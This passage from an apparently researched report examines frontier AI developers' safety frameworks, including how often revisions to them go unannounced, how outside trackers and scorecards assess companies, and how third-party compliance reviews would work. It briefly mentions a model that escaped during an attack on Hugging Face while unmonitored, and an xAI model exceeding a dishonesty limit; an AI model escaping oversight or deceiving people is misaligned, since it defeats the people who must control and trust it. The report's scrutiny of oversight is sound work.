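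Anthropic made the decision before the listing. In its filing of 26 October, it told investors that it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month", very probably the same delay. It listed the postponement as a risk and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company using a delay mainly to sell shares would more likely have advertised it as an achievement before the sale. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, because false statements in a filing carry legal risk, though outsiders cannot verify the original date.

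Concern about reputation better explains what the companies left unchanged. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing. It did give up some sales by holding back the general release of certain newer models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays" (Scripps News). But postponing a training run loses a company little revenue in the quarter it announces the delay, because the model would not have been on sale yet.

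### Pressure from employees

Researchers who object to a release can influence a company quickly because it needs them to build the next model. The best evidence is the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, which followed concerns from OpenAI researchers. However, the researchers presumably also had the test results, and managers might have reached the same conclusion from those.

At Anthropic, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI shortly before Amodei's first essay. This timing is the only evidence that the resignation changed Amodei's plans, and Anthropic had already paused training environments in August.

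Employees can also influence developers more slowly, through recruitment. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices led them to choose Anthropic. After a few candidates do so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in that practice. This could help a safeguard spread between developers even where no law requires it.

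### Pledges between rivals

OpenAI's summer pauses came before Amodei's first essay, so they cannot have been a response to Anthropic's pledges. But reciprocity does explain the spread of embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The pledge was easy to match because it did not require either company to slow down.

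Anthropic was more cautious about steps beyond the evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors everything else in the pacing proposal had to apply across the industry. The delay it disclosed in the same filing shows that it was willing to slow down alone to some extent, but it had not promised to do so again.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published an essay calling for shared capability thresholds that no developer should pass without adequate safeguards. It did not announce a matching delay or waiting period. OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)). Larkfield and Brightwater, the two invented companies, had the same difficulty.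 Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to report what they found, but Mowshowitz says the labs have not yet given them the full access promised.

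## How much of each revision do developers announce?

The old and new texts of a company's safety framework are usually public, but few readers compare them. Most depend on the developer's own account of what changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu checked eight revisions against these accounts and found that the developers had fully announced 36% of the material changes (those that alter what a commitment requires), partly announced 34%, and left out 30%.

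### How to track a document

The first step is to save every version as published, since a company can replace a file without keeping the old one online. Zhu recovered more than a dozen files from the Internet Archive. He then calculated each file's hash, a short string of characters that depends on the file's exact contents. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same file Zhu used. A hash does not prove when a company published a file, or that the company wrote it, so Zhu also recorded where he found each file.

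The next step is to match the old commitments with the new ones, and the last is to check whether the company's account identifies each difference.

Several organisations do parts of this work. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that, according to Gallagher, tracks both changes to the companies' safety policies and violations of them. Watchtower is useful for finding individual cases, including unannounced edits, but it does not measure what share of their edits the companies announce.

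Automated services check pages more often but do not reliably separate important edits from minor ones. Open Terms Archive checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, but it focuses on the rules for using the products. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and includes safety frameworks.

In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, with a hash for each version. The versions differed only in a list of links to other articles, but the service described the framework as now leading with one of those articles. The compared text was only eight sentences long, so the software was evidently checking the web page that introduces the framework and could have missed a change to the framework itself.

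Eight days later, ConductAtlas (2026) counted three added sentences on OpenAI's main safety page. All three appear to be the message a browser shows when it cannot play a video. The page had also stopped featuring OpenAI's 2025 post about the Preparedness Framework. That change might interest a reader more, but ConductAtlas labelled the whole update "low severity".

ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* also classifies changes by whether they are good or bad for consumers. This makes sense for a privacy policy but less sense for a safety framework, because a customer may not notice, or may even benefit, when a developer drops a test that was delaying a release.

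Other trackers help readers find old versions. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, has a separate record for the superseded *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and marks it as "defunct". METR lists the dates on which companies published and last updated their frameworks. Neither approach works well if a company changes the text but keeps the version number and the date.

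### Files replaced under the same label

Zhu found nine framework files whose text developers had changed without updating the version label. Seven of the twelve developers had done this at least once. Most of the edits were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft restored missing letters in a file where it had committed to keeping a model's risk at "lor medium".

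Only one of the nine replacements, Meta's from March 2025, contained material changes. Meta narrowed the framework's scope and replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for withholding a model. It also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of a new risk, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu did not count that edit as material, though another reader might.

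Comparing hashes detects all nine replacements immediately, but someone still has to read both texts to tell a corrected surname from a narrower scope.

### How Zhu coded the revisions

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that have published a framework: 31 labelled versions, three Korean-language copies of Naver's framework and the nine replacements. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave him 19 pairs of consecutive versions. He used twelve of them for his main results.

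Five of the seven pairs Zhu left out were Anthropic revisions with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. The other two were Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Across the twelve pairs, he traced 710 commitment instances, counting a promise once in each pair where it appears.

He treated a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
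- what triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the developer
- what the developer must disclose
- what must happen as a result

When a developer drops an item from a list in a commitment, Zhu counts the change as material if the list begins with "including", because the list then defines the commitment's scope. He does not count it if the list begins with "for example", because the rule is the same without the example.

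Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each material change. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, lowers the standard for its pathogen filter from 99% to 95%. Its account of the revision could earn any of four codes:

| Code | What a reader of the account learns | Larkfield's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | "We lowered the standard for our filter" |
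| Partly announced | This commitment, or its type, changed in some way | "We revised the standard for our filter" |
| Silent | Nothing specific | "We made edits for clarity" |
| No changelog | Nothing | Larkfield publishes no account |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

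Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Neither rate is defined for a revision with no account.

Zhu codes a change as "announced" even if the developer described only the type of commitment and the direction of the change. For example, Anthropic's version 2.2 included a provision for deleting a model's weights, which version 3.0 dropped. Anthropic did not mention this provision in its announcement, but it did explain that it was replacing some of its stricter promises with "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu therefore counts the removal as announced, although readers would have had to compare the two versions to learn about it.

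### Two changes and their codes

Microsoft promised reviews every six months in the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), but later weakened this to at least every twelve months. It described the change in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could learn from this that the timing had changed, but not that reviews might become less frequent. Zhu therefore coded the change as partly announced, and it counts as silent only under the strict rate.

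Readers of Microsoft's changelog could also miss improvements. The company had promised to publish updates as it adopted them, but only "where appropriate". In 2026 it promised to publish all material revisions within 30 days of adoption, a firmer commitment on the whole. None of the changelog's six entries clearly describes this change.

OpenAI changed its commitment on outside testing without announcing it. In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that outsiders could test its models more thoroughly. Version 2 has no such standing promise. OpenAI now says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The new clause does not mention governments.

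Zhu first coded OpenAI's promise about access for researchers and governments as removed, then changed the code to weakened because the clause about outside evaluators partly overlaps with it. Either way, none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this access. OpenAI did announce there that it was giving lower priority to safety drills, which were the subject of the next promise in the Beta version. The omission does not show that OpenAI gave outsiders less access in practice.

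### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Zhu found 32 material changes in Google DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to 3.0. The company announced 8 of them, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13.

Strict rate = (13 + 11) ÷ 32 = 0.75

Lenient rate = 13 ÷ 32 = 0.41

One partly announced change was Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" from its threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers could tell from this where to look, but the word suggested greater precision, even though removing the number made the threshold less precise.

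Google DeepMind fully announced eight changes, all of them favourable to the company. Zhu's figures imply that five were new commitments and three strengthened existing ones. The company fully announced none of the 17 changes that loosened its framework.

### The overall rates

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. The other four, all xAI's, had none.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
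|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
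| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

A developer can keep its changes out of these totals by publishing no account of them. xAI's four revisions cont 88 material changes, all of which are left out. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%. Excluding Anthropic's redlined revisions has the opposite effect and raises the reported rates, because a redline shows readers every edit.

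Zhu tested how much a redline helps, using Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Without it, two of the five would have counted as unannounced under the strict reading, even though Anthropic had published two written summaries. But a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, and for two of the five changes, no Anthropic document stated whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment.

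Longer explanations did not reliably inform readers better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words, and the revision's strict rate was 67%. Google DeepMind's list for version 3.1 had 358 words, and the strict rate was 48%. Zhu found that accounts with more separate items tended to leave less unannounced (a correlation of −0.58), and he argues that developers should have to list every material change. But eight revisions are too few to establish that pattern, and the correlation almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Changelogs did only slightly better than blog posts and other prose accounts (strict rates of 61% versus 70%), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

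The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides a document. If a company rewrites one section and loosens three promises in it, a one-line changelog entry may leave all three unannounced. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. These lower figures are useful for deciding which parts of a framework to reread, but the original figures are more relevant to someone who depends on a particular promise.

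Neither method weights changes by importance. A developer that announced nineteen small edits and omitted one major change would have a rate of only 5%. Anthropic's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0 has one of the lowest lenient rates in the table, at 15%, but one of its twelve silent changes loosened the promise to pause, which was probably the most consequential change in the revision.

### Do revisions mostly weaken frameworks?

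Zhu reports that 75% of traced changes, meaning changes to existing commitments, weakened a framework. This counts 230 weakenings, removals and relocations among 306 changes. (His main table adds up to 307, which doesn't affect the percentage.) The share of all existing commitments that developers loosened is smaller. Across the twelve revisions, they loosened about 43%, strengthened 14% and kept the rest at the same strength.

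Of the 230 changes, 54 were mixed, meaning they also tightened the commitment in some respect. Excluding them lowers the share to 70%. The share is at least 67% whichever developer is left out. Stelling and colleagues, using a different method, also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear justification.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 230 of 480 changes, or 48%, and the frameworks no longer appear to be getting weaker overall. However, 57 of the additions came from Meta's 2026 revision. Without that revision, the share of weakenings is 55%.

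The 75% figure matters more to an employee or customer who relied on an existing promise, since a new promise about something else does not replace the old one. The 48% figure is more relevant to whether developers are committing to less in total, although it gives every change the same weight.

### Do developers announce good news more readily?

Under the strict reading, developers left 70% of weakenings silent but only 52% of strengthenings. The full breakdown gives a more complicated picture:

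| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 weakenings, removals and relocations | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
| 54 strengthenings | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |

Developers completely omitted the two kinds of change at almost the same rate, 33% and 30%, a difference well within the range of chance. However, they were much more likely to raise the subject of a weakening without making clear that it was one.

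Part of this gap could arise because companies like to describe their revisions as improvements. Suppose Larkfield raises its filter standard for questions about pathogens and lowers it for questions about cyberattacks, then writes that it has "strengthened our filter requirements". Under Zhu's rules, Larkfield has announced the first change but only partly announced the second, because it gave the wrong direction for cyberattacks. This would mislead readers even if Larkfield did not intend it to. Real announcements often have a similar tone. When OpenAI released version 2 of its framework, it promised "a sharper focus" and "stronger requirements".

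The statistical evidence for the gap is also weaker than it first appears. Zhu reports about a 2% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, but the test treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision are covered by the same account and probably have the same author, and Zhu warns that such tests overstate their precision for this reason.

Comparing changes within each revision avoids some of that problem. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were more likely than strengthenings to go unannounced. If either direction were equally likely in each revision, a count of seven or more would occur about 3.5% of the time. But OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the two rates were nearly equal, at 77% and 75%. Developers probably describe favourable changes more clearly, but Zhu's data do not establish this.

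Meta openly recorded the end of its "Do not release" rule in its changelog, which shows that companies do not always hide bad news.

### How reliable are the codes?

Zhu gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the texts and his written rules, and it did most of the initial coding. He then checked 244 of the 710 rows. He spot-checked 45 of the other 466, changed one, and accepted the rest.

He later had the same model repeat the coding three times without access to the earlier codes. For 249 rows, at least one run gave a different code from his, so he reviewed those rows again and had new copies of the model code them independently. He ultimately changed 125 of the announcement codes, most often from "silent" to "partly announced".

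These corrections lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Before the corrections, Zhu could have reported that developers said nothing about roughly half of their material changes. The strict rate is therefore more robust, and the lenient rate depends heavily on how vague a hint can be and still count.

Zhu also gave a sample of 50 rows to two other Claude models. They agreed closely with him about whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment. Agreement about announcements was lower, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The finding that developers describe weakenings less clearly depends on that distinction, so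 it is less secure than the finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings.

No human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. He also designed the rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disputes. Agreement between the models therefore shows that they could apply his rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules were right.

Anthropic also made every model used for the coding, and its two revisions contain 165 of the 392 changes with an account. Claude models might rate Anthropic's explanations too favorably, though the results don't show this. Leaving out Anthropic's revisions raises the strict rate only from 64% to 66%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 35%. The main result therefore doesn't depend on how the models rated Anthropic, but they could still share a tendency to misread changelogs in general. Zhu has published the sample and instructions so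 that others can repeat the coding.

### Does silence mean concealment?

A changelog can omit a change for ordinary reasons. At Larkfield, a security engineer might rewrite a chapter and drop a sentence about audits because it seemed redundant. A policy manager might then write the changelog from a list of the revision's five main aims, without knowing the sentence had existed. Zhu compares this to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, called structural secrecy: when specialists each handle their own part of the work, nobody may see the combined effect.

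Zhu thinks structural secrecy cannot explain why weakenings would go unannounced more often than strengthenings. He thinks a better explanation is the theory that organisations show outsiders one set of rules while doing something else. But the difference is only three percentage points on the lenient reading, so it gives that theory little support. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts of a framework, and he does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything.

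The omission in Anthropic's account of its 2024 revision is harder to attribute to inattention, because the omitted change concerned the central promise of its policy. Still, readers cannot tell from the text whether anyone decided to leave the change out. They would need drafts, internal messages or an explanation from the people who wrote the changelog.

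## How can outsiders tell whether practice matches the text?

Outsiders can't detect a change in practice by comparing versions of a safety framework if the text stays the same. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, hired specialists last year to attack its pathogen filter for two weeks, and this year hires a cheaper team for an afternoon. The filter still meets its 99% standard and Larkfield has kept its written commitment, but the result is much weaker evidence that the filter can withstand attack. Outsiders have to infer such a change from indirect evidence unless the company lets someone in to check.

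### Traces of practice

The system card is the most direct evidence outsiders have of a lab's practice. If Larkfield's card stated the attackers' hours last year and omits them this year, a reader has reason to ask why. But Larkfield writes the card and decides how much detail to include. Cards are most useful when they contain numbers that readers can compare with other numbers. Gallagher could point out that Grok Code Fast 1 was over xAI's limit on dishonesty because both the limit and the model's result were public.

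Release dates help outsiders check whether a company met a framework's deadlines, such as a requirement to do something before a launch or within a set number of months. The dates are rarely enough on their own, because outsiders usually don't know when the company finished training a model or began testing it.

Reports by outside testers are stronger evidence because the company doesn't write them. A tester might disclose, for example, that it had only an afternoon to run its tests. But the company still decides which testers get access and for how long, and a tester that expects to be invited back may soften its report.

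Staffing changes are weaker evidence. A team that has lost half its members probably can't run all the same tests, and a job advert can show that a post is empty. But people change jobs for many reasons, and even a public dispute may reveal little about particular safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The firings are evidence of a serious conflict, but an outsider can't tell from them which tests, if any, OpenAI had dropped.

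Leaks and incident reports can reveal what published documents would not. The public learned only after the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Such evidence tends to come after the damage is done, and it covers only the lapses that somebody noticed.

### Late and missing system cards

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. It published a card the following month. Google had done something similar that spring, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model about three weeks before publishing its card.

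A late card proves that the company reported late, but not that it tested late. xAI might have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write them up, or it might have run some of them afterwards. A developer could easily show which happened by dating each test. Whether lateness breaks a promise also depends on the wording. If a framework promises to share results without saying when, a delay is hard to call a violation.

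xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. In August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4, xAI issued a final version without those thresholds. An outsider would need both versions of the framework and the test results to see that xAI dropped a limit shortly after releasing a model that exceeded it. xAI had called the earlier version a draft, which makes the removal less serious, and it may have removed the thresholds for reasons unrelated to Grok 4's results.

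California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Complaints about xAI have shifted from whether it publishes results to what it tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, describes "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on how well its models do AI research. It also reports no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover the framework xAI issued at the end of that month.

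### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

On 17 August 2026, several outlets relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gives the story as it first appeared. OpenAI then denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026) for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

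The two accounts disagree mostly about whether several subject leads under one head of safety still make up a team. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Constantin writes that this arrangement is not in dispute. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

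That is partly a disagreement about a word, but the structure could matter. Constantin worries that no single team "now holds the whole picture", and that two specialists who each see half of a dangerous combination of abilities might both miss it. OpenAI could reply that Jain sees the whole picture. An outsider would learn more from facts that neither side has supplied, such as how many people do this work now compared with June, and who now writes the assessment that determines a model's risk level.

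The other evidence is mixed. Adnkronos reports that OpenAI had already dissolved three groups concerned with long-term risk since 2024 (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment). Its safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left. This makes the pessimistic reading more plausible. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also lists commercial executives among the recent departures, including the chief revenue officer, so people were not leaving only the safety side. OpenAI was also evidently still doing assessments, since it confirmed its first Critical rating, for Astra, on 1 September.

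Coverage by these four outlets adds little to the evidence, because all four drew on the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources. The two that carried OpenAI's denial received the same statement.

### The White House promises, scored

Traces like these usually turn up at companies that journalists watch. In a scoring study, researchers ask the same questions about every company. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

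The mean score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first with 83%, while Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they scored eight of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%. The three indicators there were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider threat programme.

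The study counts only public evidence, so good practice that a company doesn't disclose scores zero. Meta scored zero on weight security and 67% overall. Publishing an adequate account of all three measures would have raised its total to 77%.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to be secretive about security. But they observe that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could say more. That seems right at least for the insider programme, since confirming that one exists would help a thief very little.

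The method can also score a company too generously. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The seven companies that do make them averaged 84%. The scorers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of such abuse.

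### Four scores for one company

Besides the 67%, Meta recently received 21% from Stelling and colleagues, 31 out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and a D+ from the Future of Life Institute. These assessments measure different things, so the gaps between their results don't show that any of them is wrong.

Stelling and colleagues score only the text of a framework. They use 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They score each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm promise more than a "may consider". They exclude system cards because a card may record something the company did once and never promised to repeat. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which had 20%, because Meta explained more explicitly in its framework how harms could arise and how it would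 monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that also counted other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score for text can be wrong about practice in both directions: too low for a careful company with a thin document, and too high for a careless one with a detailed document. The criteria also check whether a provision exists, not whether it is any good, so a company can earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything. An imaginary company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the leader, so every company could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that already exist.

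The transparency index measures disclosure in general. Stanford researchers score developers on 100 indicators covering areas such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Much of this is not directly relevant to a promise to withhold a dangerous model, but outsiders generally have less to check a company's safety claims against when it discloses little about its models.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest and relies most on judgement. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to military use. Seven outside experts read the evidence on nine companies and grade them, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

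| Assessment | What it scores | Who scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on the White House promises | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | What each company had published about itself by the end of 2024 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | Staff of SaferAI, which also helped to write one of the frameworks (G42's) | The frameworks alone; for Anthropic, version 2.2 |
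| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 companies' disclosure about their models | Researchers at Stanford | Companies' disclosures |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices and policies | Seven outside experts | Public material to 3 June 2026 and a survey |

The institute's reviewers describe a "moving goalpost", saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approach a dangerous level, and that this has undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The finding mainly concerns the companies' written commitments, more than their practice, and broadly fits the revisions already described. "Voided" would be too strong for OpenAI, which still promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

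Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. A different panel might well have graded more generously. The panel's leanings matter less for the claim about pause commitments, which anyone can check against the documents.

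The survey is another weakness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and the last three received the only failing grades. They may have had little to report, but they also gave up the chance to earn credit for anything they do in private. It is therefore hard to tell bad practice from silence, as in the White House study. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own controls.

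### Comparing one year with the next

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index itself also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time.

The newcomers can't account for the whole fall. If the nine other companies had kept an average of 58, all four newcomers would have needed to score about zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The rest of the fall must come from stricter indicators, companies disclosing less, or both. The same causes could explain why Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. To tell them apart, someone would have to score Meta's 2024 disclosures under the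 2025 rules.

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its earlier indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so its editions are easier to compare. But OpenAI's drop from C+ to C since the winter edition means very little, because its score was 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. SaferAI changed its method more. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, whereas the later study covers only the frameworks. A company's rating could therefore have risen or fallen between the two even if its policy stayed the same.

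### How a compliance review would work

None of these scorers could go into Larkfield and ask how long the attackers had. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer might do so. It considers reviews that a company commissions voluntarily rather than audits required by law. The reviewer checks whether the company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

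The company first has to choose a reviewer. The large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and handle secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two.

Next, somebody has to turn the framework into things a reviewer can test. One way is to list controls, which are specific practices that are either in place or not. For Larkfield's filter rule, the controls might be that the attackers do no other paid work for Larkfield, that they spend at least 80 hours on the task, that they attack the same version customers will get, and that a named executive signs the result before the launch. The afternoon test fails only because of the 80-hour minimum. Since the company or a firm it hires writes the controls, Larkfield could pass by leaving that minimum out.

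The reviewer then gathers evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers of increasing access:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and published documents, which would identify who is responsible for testing the filter.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and approval emails, which would establish that a test took place and when someone signed it off.
- **Operational:** staff interviews and observation of the work, which could bring out that the attackers had one afternoon.
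- **Technical:** system logs and access to the model, with which the reviewer could repeat the attack.

A reviewer limited to the first tier would probably find nothing wrong at Larkfield. Each further tier makes the findings more reliable but also gives the reviewer more information that could leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 third-party security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by recording which files a reviewer opens or by keeping documents in a supervised room. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed in September 2026 should reach at least the third tier if they get the access the companies promised.

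Reviewers usually test a random selection of controls. Suppose Larkfield has 40 controls and neglects four. A reviewer who tests ten has about a 30% chance of missing all four, and one who tests twenty has about a 5% chance. A clean report therefore means little unless the reviewer discloses how many of the controls they tested.

A reviewer also has a motive to be lenient if it wants to keep a large client or sells that client other services. Homewood and colleagues think reviewers' concern for their reputations partly restrains such leniency, and they advise companies to choose a reviewer that does no other paid work for them. A reviewer can also wrongly fail a company, which then suffers undeserved bad publicity. Employees may withhold what they know for fear of retaliation.

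Vague commitments are the hardest obstacle, because even an excellent reviewer can't find a breach of a promise that the company "may consider" something. Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test. That list might be more valuable to outsiders than the reviewers' verdict on compliance.

Outsiders may not see either. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces only that a review took place and delays no launch because of the findings. In the most thorough, it publishes a summary, gives key stakeholders the detailed results, and postpones certain steps until it complies in the most important areas. They recommend repeating the more demanding versions every twelve months. A company can release several models in that time, so Larkfield could hire the specialists for the month of the review and go back to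 the cheaper team for the next launch.

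## When does a company gain by disclosing a change?

In the eight revisions Zhu checked, developers left 30% of the material changes out of their accounts. Under the simplest theory of disclosure, a company should nearly always disclose what it knows, because readers will take its silence as bad news. Economists have studied why sellers stay silent anyway since the early 1980s, and their explanations fit safety commitments fairly well.

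### Why silence should look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the basic argument in 1981. Suppose many companies have revised their safety frameworks. Let *v* be how a fully informed reader would rate a revision, from 0 (a serious weakening with no good reason) to 1 (a clear improvement), with all values equally likely. Each company knows its own *v* and wants readers to rate its revision as highly as possible.

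If every company keeps quiet, readers can only assume the average, 0.5. This underestimates a company at 0.8, so it publishes a full account, as does every other company above 0.5. Readers now know that the silent companies are all below 0.5 and assume 0.25. That gives the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

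The argument assumes that readers can verify what a company tells them, that disclosure costs nothing, and that readers know the company has something to disclose.

Changes to a framework's text are easy to verify, since anyone with both versions can check a changelog against them, but claims about a company's practice are much harder to verify. If Larkfield, the invented developer, truthfully reports a thorough test of its pathogen filter, a company that barely tested its own can publish the same claim. Readers who can't tell the two apart will discount both, so Larkfield gains little by being honest.

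In this theory, vague statements shouldn't help a company, because sceptical readers assume the least favourable thing a true statement could mean. When Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, a sceptical reader would have guessed that some had become looser. Most people don't read corporate announcements this way.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia relaxed the second assumption in 1983. Suppose a company that discloses pays a fixed cost *c*, so it ends up with *v* − *c*. Companies below some cutoff *t* stay silent. Since *v* is evenly spread, the silent companies average *t*/2, and readers treat them accordingly. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

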